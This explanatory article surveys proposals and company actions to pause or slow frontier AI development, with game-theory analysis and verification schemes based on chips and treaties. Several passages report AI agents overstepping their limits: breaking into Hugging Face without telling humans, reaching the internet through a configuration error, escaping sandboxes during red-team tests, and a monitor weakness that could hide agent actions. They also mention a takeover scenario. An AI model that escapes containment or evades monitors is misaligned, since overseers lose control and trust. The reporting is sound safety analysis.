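OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, in March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to "include all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. Other AI research could continue, and the laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts could audit. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

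No laboratory announced a pause. Altman publicly rejected the letter because he thought it lacked technical detail, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026). He also said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company may have stayed within the letter's limit for months without agreeing to it. Google was already training Gemini, which it presented in December as better than GPT-4 on most tests. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

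Some researchers who worried about the present harms of language models, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He argued that the models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone much, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about alignment research, but the signatories also wanted shared rules and outside auditors, which didn't depend on stronger models. Three years later, Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI was making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

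In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in AI; Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; and Prince Harry. The institute also released a poll in which 64 percent of 2,000 American adults said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proved safe, or that nobody should ever build it. That figure combines two different opinions, and a campaigning organisation commissioned the poll, but the result is consistent with the range of people who signed.

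None of the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement. Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI, objected that it was too vague to turn into policy. He was right that it did not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how anyone would recognise superintelligence before building it.

### OpenAI stops twice

By 2026 some of the pressure was coming from inside the companies. In late July more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development, according to The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). In September the researcher Jacob Coxon quit and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked, of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew more than 150 million views.

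OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Libero's *L’IA sta andando troppo veloce* (2026) reports that for two weeks the company suspended reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned training run. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place.

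OpenAI paused training and evaluation in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. During the pause, it also stopped its most capable models from using tools. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026) dates the pause from 25 September, when OpenAI announced it without giving an end date. OpenAI says that work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, which would put the start at about 20 September. The company kept selling finished models during the pause, and four days after the announcement it released a new one that it rated "critical" for cybersecurity.

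During part of the pause, OpenAI tested its security by having teams of its agents try to escape from restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and barred internet access before it resumed training.

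OpenAI made more concrete repairs in those 11 days than came out of the 38-month pause in funding for gain-of-function research, largely because it knew which failure it was looking for. Outsiders have not confirmed all of the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, had found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

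The US government has also paused a model, Anthropic's Fable, though it stopped only deployment. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about this in *AI #173*, on the seventh day of the pause. Fable would repair security flaws in a program a user gave it, and the user could work out an attack from the repair. Officials said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed this. Mowshowitz thought that impossible, because a model must recognise insecure code to write secure code. Anthropic was releasing a newer version of Fable by November, so the pause was not permanent, but its exit condition was as badly written as those of some moratoriums in biology.

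### What Amodei asked for and what Anthropic did

Anthropic had suggested in June that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. In a September essay, Amodei dropped the demand that everyone agree first. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents at OpenAI had behaved like a devoted collective. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

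His plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. The companies would use the extra time to run their systems more carefully, improve alignment and testing, and learn how models work internally.

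Rival executives approved, including Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. But Altman wrote that "when we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'", as The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports. He accepted that progress would be slower than it could be, because monitoring and written safety arguments before large training runs take time and money.

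On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would grow if safety work had not gone well enough by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time.

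The 14-day wait that he announced in the same essay exempts work on safety and security, and Anthropic decides what counts.

Amodei also outlined a US law that would require companies to assess risks before training a model and to submit to testing by government agencies or licensed organisations. The law would let the government temporarily halt the development or release of a model that was too dangerous. Every frontier company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using its latest model to train successors, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*.

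These delays are short by Amodei's standard. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length, 14-day waits would add up to a year after about 26 models, 60-day waits after about six, and 90-day waits after about four. The actual delay would be shorter, since people would keep working during the wait. The proposed law could still add a meaningful amount of time, but Anthropic's voluntary rule is closer to a trial run, and Amodei calls it an experiment.

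A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how capable AI becomes, whereas Amodei's waiting periods would limit how fast it gets there. They want to cap how far superintelligence can exceed people, and to raise the cap as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Laboratories would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of capability levels. They say OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. But they gave no figure for the first cap and left open how it would be enforced. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they also left open the role of governments.

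### Senators, the United Nations and a lawsuit

Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, went much further in *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026). He called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, and announced a bill that would direct the US government to prevent superintelligence at home and abroad. He stressed that none of the OpenAI agents behind the July break-in had told a human what was happening.

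His announcement gave no length for the pause and no condition for ending it. It also described superintelligence as a mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control". Read strictly, that definition would exclude a superintelligence whose developer claimed to be able to control it, as every developer would.

Many world leaders supported slowing down when they met at the United Nations later that month, but few asked for a halt. Anthony Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, recounts in *Statement* that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for cooperation and common standards for testing models. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre welcomed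 the speeches but thought them too weak, and wanted every country to stop the development of recursive self-improvement.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November, according to the trade publication Claims Journal. They want to block further development of the most advanced models. Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A ruling in their favor would not require a vote in Congress, but it would restrain only the companies they sued.

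### Which of these are moratoriums?

| Halt or proposal | What stops | Who decides | How long | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training models stronger than GPT-4 | Laboratories, or else governments | At least 6 months | No laboratory agreed |
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Left open | Until conditions are met | Many signatures, no prohibition |
| Fable | Public use of one model | US government | At least 7 days | Anthropic later released a newer version |
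| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | OpenAI | 2 weeks | Further training, then a second pause |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluating and tool use of its top models | OpenAI | 11 days | Repairs, then training resumed |
| Sanders's bill | Advanced AI, and superintelligence for good | Congress | Pause of unstated length | Announced in September |
| Public Citizen's lawsuit | Further development by five companies | A court | For the court to settle | Filed in November |
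| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Anthropic | At least 6 weeks | Due to end in January |
| Anthropic's wait | Use of each new top model to build later ones | Anthropic | 14 days | Adopted in November |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same use, at every frontier company | Congress | 60 to 90 days | Proposal only |

The 2023 letter called for a moratorium on a defined activity for a minimum period. The 2025 statement calls for a "prohibition", but with conditions for lifting it, so this too would be a moratorium, though possibly a very long one. Sanders wants a moratorium on one thing and a ban on another.

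OpenAI's September pause is the clearest moratorium anyone has carried out on frontier AI. It covered a defined set of activities, which the company resumed after making repairs. It was much smaller than the worldwide halt of 1974. A company that pauses alone can prevent its own accidents, but its rivals continue their work.

Anthropic's delay is harder to classify. The company postponed one stage of work that had not begun, while its other research and its products continued, so the delay counts as pacing, like the 14-day wait. Amodei's proposed waiting period would slow every company in the same way. His proposal to let the government block training is different because it would create a standing power to impose moratoriums on particular models. Its effect would depend on how often officials used that power.

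### Are the companies serving themselves?

Companies rarely ask to be restrained, so critics look for what they gain when they do. Anthropic suggested a slowdown in June, days after filing confidentially to go public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalls the old charge of "doom marketing", that the company advertises its products by calling them dangerously good. The November essay appeared eleven days after the shares began trading. They closed 15.9 percent higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

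Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the most detailed case against Anthropic. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, so outsiders can't confirm that it moved. Anthropic had already told investors in October, in the prospectus for its share sale, that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. It still released its products on schedule, with one new model ten days after the September essay and two more ten days before the listing.

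Some of this evidence is weak. The shares had fallen the week before, and Tech Trenches concedes that index funds had to buy the stock on the day of the essay because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. The prospectus supports Anthropic's case as much as it weakens it. The delay is probably real, since a false statement there carries legal risk, and the company warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue.

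METR's finding that Anthropic was speeding up is more awkward. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while METR was still doing its review. The speed is a good reason for his alarm, but it also means that his own company showed little outward sign of slowing down by early November.

A better argument from self-interest is that the leading companies would benefit from the rules they want for everyone. If all companies have to wait, the ones in front tend to stay there, and a large company can more easily afford evaluators and audits. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. On the other hand, Musk supported Amodei even though Musk's own company was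 behind. The company with the best model would also lose the most from having to wait before using its newest model for research.

The evidence of danger doesn't come only from the companies. AISI ran its own tests and warned the British prime minister, and Coxon gave up a job to speak out. The companies' self-interest is a good reason to let someone else decide when a pause begins and ends. OpenAI alone judged in October that its repairs were good enough, and Anthropic alone will decide in January whether it is satisfied.

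Calls for limits have also drawn criticism. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), the AI editor of *Fortune*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

### The reasons they give against stopping

Amodei rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely.

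The first reason is an objection only to a pause that leaves those states out. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, his real objection is that agreement is hard to get, and he should be putting much of his effort into getting it. If he wouldn't, the other two reasons have to justify his opposition without the first.

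The benefits of AI matter to Amodei personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Bostrom similarly argues that people would die waiting for those benefits during a pause, which is a stronger objection to a thirty-year pause than to a two-year one.

Most of the disagreement is about his third reason. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but he does not say in the essay's opening argument what evidence would change his mind. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would learn this in time. OpenAI's experience in July is not encouraging, because its staff saw the warning signs weeks before they understood them. A promise to stop is worth much more if the company has written down in advance what would trigger it.

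Altman also argues against stopping because he fears that too much power will end up in too few hands. He wants a "narrow middle path" on which no single country or laboratory gets far ahead, and he and Brockman see competition as a protection. This is a reason for careful companies not to stop alone and leave the field to others. It is a much weaker argument against a halt that keeps every laboratory where it is, although whoever enforced that halt would gain power instead.

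The companies also say they cannot arrange such a halt by themselves. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, and Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions so that companies can cooperate on safety. Altman thinks the laboratories can start on measures such as independent auditors without waiting for an exemption.

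## Would rivals keep to a pause, and could it be checked?

An antitrust exemption would let American companies slow down together, but it would not bind their competitors in China. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a country that pauses alone, like a company that does, could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. A long pause would therefore need at least the American and Chinese governments to take part, and they distrust each other. It would last only if neither gained much by cheating, or if each could catch the other in time.

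### A game between two countries

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show when a country would gain by cheating. Suppose two equally strong countries must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or halt. Winning is worth 10 points. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and expects 5. If only one races, the country that halts gets −5 because it falls under its rival's power. If both halt, each gets 0. But if one or both race, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that takes 100 points from each country.

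| Chance of disaster | Both race | Race while the rival halts | Halt while the rival races | Both halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 8 | −7 | 0 |
| 8% | −3 | 2 | −13 | 0 |
| 20% | −15 | −10 | −25 | 0 |

At 2 percent, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, and both do better if they race than if they halt. This is true for any *p* below 5 percent, because two racing countries each get 5 − 100*p*, which is then more than the 0 they would get by halting. Governments that think the danger is this small have no use for a pause, even one that inspectors could check perfectly.

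Between 5 and 10 percent, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if both halted, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. At 8 percent, for example, a country whose rival has halted gets 2 by racing and 0 by halting too. So both race, and each gets −3.

When the risk of disaster, *p*, is above 10 percent, racing against a halted rival has a negative expected value, 10 − 100*p*. Each country then prefers to halt if the other does, but will still race if it expects the other to race. If a country thinks its rival will halt with probability *q*, it should halt when *p* × *q* is more than 10 percent. At a 20 percent risk of disaster, it must be more than 50 percent sure that its rival will halt, and at 12 percent, more than 83 percent sure.

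Inspections can supply some of that confidence, and they also deter cheating in the prisoner's dilemma. If a country detects cheating early and starts racing too, the cheat gets 5 − 100*p* instead of 10 − 100*p*. At an 8 percent risk, cheating then yields 2 if undetected and −3 if detected, so its expected value is negative once the chance of detection passes 40 percent. At a 6 percent risk, the chance of detection must be above 80 percent, so imperfect inspections can be enough, but they have to be better when the danger looks smaller.

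All of this depends on what governments believe about *p*. One government that thinks the risk is low is enough to start a race. If one thinks the risk is 2 percent and the other thinks it is 20, the first will race, and the second will then do best to race as well.

In this game, a country that halts alone does worse by 10 and is no safer, because the game assumes the danger is the same whether one country races or two. That assumption fails if the danger depends on how many countries are racing, or on how much they hurry. A lone racer might take more care, or might slow down because it could no longer learn from the leader's work. In either case one country's halt would lower the risk for both, and the country that halted would gain overall if this cut the chance of disaster by more than ten percentage points. A country can also gain by halting first if its rival then follows.

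### When a pause is in each country's interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful result with a richer game. They also have two countries that choose between racing and pausing. If a racing country wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. What each country should do depends on four variables:

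- The capability gap is how far one country is ahead of the other.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, when a safe loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is measured against the value of winning safely. A cost of 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty is how unclear it is what superintelligence requires, or whether anyone can build it. The more uncertainty there is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

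As the cost of losing control rises, a country first becomes willing to pause if its rival pauses, and later becomes willing to pause even if its rival races. For two equal countries, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty | Cost above 1.6 | Cost above 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, uncertainty doubled | Cost above 0.8 | Cost above 2.2 |
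| Safe loser keeps 30% of the prize, low uncertainty | Cost above 0.8 | Cost above 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds". In Preemption, the cost is too low to restrain anyone, and both countries race. In Trust, each would pause if it could rely on the other to do the same. In Safe Harmony, the cost is so high that both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the country behind races to overtake it. Subversion occurs at costs between about 1 and 3.7 when uncertainty is low, the winner takes everything and the leader would win nine times in ten if both played the same strategy. Above 3.7, the country behind prefers to pause too.

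Most people would consider human extinction more than nine times as bad as winning is good. In this model, a government that agreed, and that thought a loss of control would mean extinction, should therefore pause even if its rival didn't. This conclusion is much stronger than the simpler game supports because the model assumes that pausing means taking full precautions, which slows a country down but leaves it some chance of winning. In the first row of the table, a country that pauses alone still reaches superintelligence first, and safely, about 18 percent of the time. If it had no chance of winning, pausing alone would never be the better choice, however bad a loss of control would be.

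A moratorium that stops the work is closer to the simpler game, so Roussel and colleagues' case for pausing unilaterally applies better to a careful slowdown. Their more modest result, that it can be rational for two countries to keep to a mutual pause, doesn't need the assumption and also holds in the simpler game once the risk passes 10 percent.

They acknowledge other simplifications. Each country chooses only once, although real governments could reconsider every few months. They model only two countries and expect that more would make a pause harder. They also treat each country as a single decision-maker, although an American president faces elections every four years. Co-author Aguirre's Future of Life Institute campaigns for the kind of moratorium the model supports, which is a reason to check the algebra, which holds up, and to examine the assumptions closely.

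They also argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as harmful, citing the October 2023 US executive order on AI safety and the government safety institutes that followed. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend among governments is less clear than the trend among researchers and voters.

### Would a one-sided halt help China?

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, says that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cites the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), Trump dismissed the risks in September and said the country had to keep upgrading its AI to stay ahead of China. International Business Times' *OpenAI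 And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) reports that Chinese researchers aren't eager to slow down either and prefer targeted safeguards.

A country that paused alone would lose more of its lead the longer it paused. MIRI's researchers estimate that the United States might be able to pause for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up could take longer than the lead because the rival would no longer benefit from the leader's progress. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American laboratories would slow Chinese ones too.

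If these estimates are roughly right, the American Enterprise Institute has a strong case against an American halt of several years but a weak one against a halt of a few months. A few months would not be enough to solve alignment but might be enough to start talks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Under this plan, if the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

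Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed to make the risk very small. Amodei says little about international agreement in his November essay, so Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown could be enough. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. On Lifland's view, American restraint alone can't be enough, whatever its effect on the negotiations.

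The danger in Lifland's plan is that negotiations could outlast the American lead over China. The 1958 nuclear test moratorium also began during negotiations, and the Soviet Union prepared for its end better than the United States did. The American government would have to decide in advance how long it could wait, and if the Chinese government knew that deadline, it could wait until then.

Amodei wants agreements with China too, but would start with the easy ones. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report, describes his proposals. The easiest agreement would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. An even harder one would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He thinks a country gives up relatively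 little by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", which is probably true if its rival slows down as well. Agreements on dangerous uses would give the two governments practice in cooperating, but wouldn't slow AI development in either country.

Rivals have checked one another before. *Who Can Say No?* cites a 1987 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. But those countries were giving up weapons they already had in excess, while a country that halts AI gives up a technology it does not yet have and whose value it may greatly overestimate.

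Continued pressure from voters might lead an American government to pause AI development even if it had foreign-policy reasons not to. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, says that most Americans, including 70 percent of Democrats, would support American companies pausing alone until Congress acts. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, has an interest in this reading because he runs a nonprofit that warns the public about AI. But 40 of 41 ballot measures about data centres went against the industry in November.

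### What inspectors would have to check

Training frontier AI models takes enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that governments could therefore check a pause by finding and monitoring these facilities, with little effect on ordinary computers.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* divides the activities authorities might need to restrict into training, inference (running a finished model to answer questions or do tasks) and post-training (further training after pretraining). Restricting training may be enough as long as no dangerous model exists.

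The paper lists 35 measures and rates how ready each one was in July 2025. "Ready" means that it faces no technological hurdle:

| Purpose | Ready | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Controlling chip factories | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring what chips do | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Monitoring developers | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Stopping models and methods from spreading | 2 | 2 | 2 |
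| Overseeing research | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The methods now ready for checking a pause mostly depend on shipping documents, visits to data centres, spies and whistleblowers. Authorities could also shut a chip factory and let others confirm the closure from satellite images and electricity use. Methods built into the machines, such as chips that securely report their location or enforce rules on their use, are the least developed. A pause that began soon would therefore need many inspectors with physical access to buildings, which governments would like less than automatic checks.

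A high rating means only that the technology exists. Tracking where leading researchers are and who employs them counts as ready, for example, though few democracies would accept it easily.

Some of the same tools could be used sooner, to enforce the United States' existing restrictions on AI chip exports. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways that officials, exporters or accredited auditors could check where chips are, who is using them and for what. They focus on methods that could be working in about a year, and note that these could help monitor a future international agreement. Export checks would be good practice for checking a pause, but an exporter has a power over its customers that one superpower doesn't have over another.

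The simplest plan in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* is to stop making AI chips. Inspectors would only have to confirm that a few dozen advanced factories were making no new ones, without working out what any computer was doing. But a halt wouldn't affect chips already delivered, so the plan quickly becomes less useful if AI computing power grows as the paper forecasts, tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

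### The terms of the draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* combines many of these measures in a full draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods. Anyone could do smaller runs without permission.

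The upper limit is deliberately low, since nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. A low limit also leaves more time to respond to a violation. *AI breakout time* takes its title from negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, where "breakout time" meant how long the country would need to make enough material for a bomb. It argues that the same idea should govern AI, because each new model speeds up work on the next. If a pause leaves more capable models in use, a cheat would need less time to reach a dangerous one.

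The draft's cap of 16 H100 chips outside monitored buildings fits its training limit of 10²⁴ calculations. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed would take about four years to reach that limit.

Governments would find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory declarations, intelligence, electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from insiders. Declarations alone would not be enough, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored buildings. As better tools became available, devices on the chips could do some of the monitoring.

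Governments would check the restrictions on research through interviews, intelligence and protection for whistleblowers. The drafters think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to push AI towards superintelligence. Work on self-driving cars and other specialised systems could continue.

These checks are meant to reveal secret violations, but they can't stop a government from openly leaving the agreement. The draft's response to that is export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, members could take further steps to disrupt or impede the project. The drafters compare this to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. The threat would put pressure on a small country, but acting on it against the United States or China would risk a war, so the agreement depends on both of them continuing to want it.

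The drafters accept that neither government wants it yet, so they propose stages, starting with openness and small confidence-building steps. They expect that a halt by the United States and China alone would fail within a couple of years, when the next most advanced developer caught up, unless the two countries could bring in or hold back everyone else.

### Chips that run models but cannot train them

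In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, including the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Holliday told Nautilus that such a chip restricts certain operations that training needs, and that designers could also make it run only approved models. The pause might last ten years, and people could keep using existing AI during that time.

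This would solve several problems for inspectors. Krueger points out that a stolen or smuggled inference-only chip still couldn't help build a better model. As the old chips went out of use, a government that wanted to break the agreement would first have to make new training chips, which would be slow and hard to hide. The plan would also avoid most of the hardware overhang, since a decade of new chips would be useless for training when the pause ended.

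The plan relies on the small number of companies that can make advanced chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that one of these machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. China has tried harder than any other country to make everything itself, but Fithian says it can build only the second-best type of machine and still needs foreign parts.

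The researchers assume that both the United States and China want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is pausing. The proposal therefore addresses mistrust between governments that want to pause, but does little about a government that thinks the danger is small. Fithian thinks other countries could slow a determined superpower considerably by cutting off its supplies, but that imposing a pause would be much harder than agreeing on one.

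The new chips would also take time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates them as moderately feasible within one to four years. Some chips now sold for inference could probably also train models, so designers would have to make future ones deliberately bad at training, in a way that withstands serious efforts to get around the restriction. Until the new chips were available in large numbers, governments would have to monitor the old ones by the methods in MIRI's draft. The new chips would replace inspections only gradually, and the first few years of the pause would be the hardest to check.

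In some versions of the plan, the approved model would be built into the chip's circuits. This makes a chip fast and easy to verify, but if the model turned out to have a dangerous flaw, its makers might have to replace the chips to remove it. A less specialised chip that accepts approved updates could reduce this problem, but it would need more checking. The owners of the approved models could also become protected monopolists, as Fithian and colleagues concede, unless governments limited their prices.

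### Old chips and secret sites

Fithian argues that nobody could easily cheat, first because of the scale of training. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, at a site in Texas larger than Central Park. A government that wanted to train a much larger model would have to divert a huge number of chips for months while pretending to use them for something else. He adds that China as a whole has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

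Krueger says the group's analysis suggests that governments could locate more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. Even so, the rest could matter. If the world had 20 million such chips, governments could miss up to 20,000, a fifth of the number that trained GPT-6 Astra. The missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners, making them less of a threat than the same number at one hidden site.

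The evidence for the 99.9 percent figure is also better for companies than for governments. Fithian points out that businesses keep extensive records of expensive computers because they write them off against tax. A state buying chips for a secret military project would have no such reason to report them, and states are the most likely to cheat on this scale. Intelligence agencies would have to find those chips. MIRI's researchers doubt that large secret state facilities exist yet, so a census of chips would be more reliable if it started soon.

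If factories keep making chips that can train AI, a pause becomes easier to break over time, even if everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that the accumulated chips, or hardware overhang, would let a country that secretly resumed work reach the frozen frontier sooner. Epoch AI estimates that chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, after five years, a government with a fixed share of the world's chips could do in four days what had taken it a year at the start. The paper finds that a pause between equally capable countries holds only if a cheater would need a long enough lead to gain a decisive advantage. Inspectors who can detect a violation within a month are useful at the start of such a pause but perhaps not at the end. This is a strong reason to prefer either inference-only chips or a halt in chip production to a limit on training alone.

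Governments also have to trust the checks. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if officials think a rival could probably fool the monitoring, their suspicion can undermine an agreement even if nobody has cheated. Governments might then demand to see everything that runs on each other's chips. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it. That would be easy to verify, but it would also cut off the AI services that people and companies were using, and the pause would lose much of its support.

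### Better algorithms and the freedom to do research

Limits on chips work only while a dangerous model needs many of them. If the computing needed kept falling threefold a year, then within five years, training that now takes 10²⁴ calculations would drop below the level at which the draft agreement requires any approval. After ten years, the work that 100,000 chips did for GPT-6 Astra would need about two. Progress would almost certainly be slower than that during a pause, because researchers need large computers to find out which ideas work. But nobody knows how much slower, and the backers of the hardwired pause say that how long it could last depends on this.

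Progress can also come in sudden jumps that averages don't show. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing needed to about a seventh, a gain that would ordinarily take about two years. MIRI's researchers worry most about another jump like this, or an entirely different approach to AI that needs far less computing, because inspectors might get no warning.

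Some proposals would therefore restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines automatically screening everything people ask AI models, and everything the models produce, for signs of forbidden research. The screening would work only on monitored chips, and running a model takes relatively few, so authorities could have high confidence in it only if they monitored virtually all AI chips. Software acting for a government or an international body would also examine the private questions of more than a billion people. A narrow filter could discard everything irrelevant, but users would have to trust that nobody widened it.

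Other measures would apply directly to researchers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists monitoring their computers and movements. The draft agreement's limits would bind academics who have never worked for an AI company, and its drafters admit that the restrictions might have to be "somewhat broad within AI". A graduate student looking for a cheaper way to train medical models could find that the method was illegal because it would also help train general ones.

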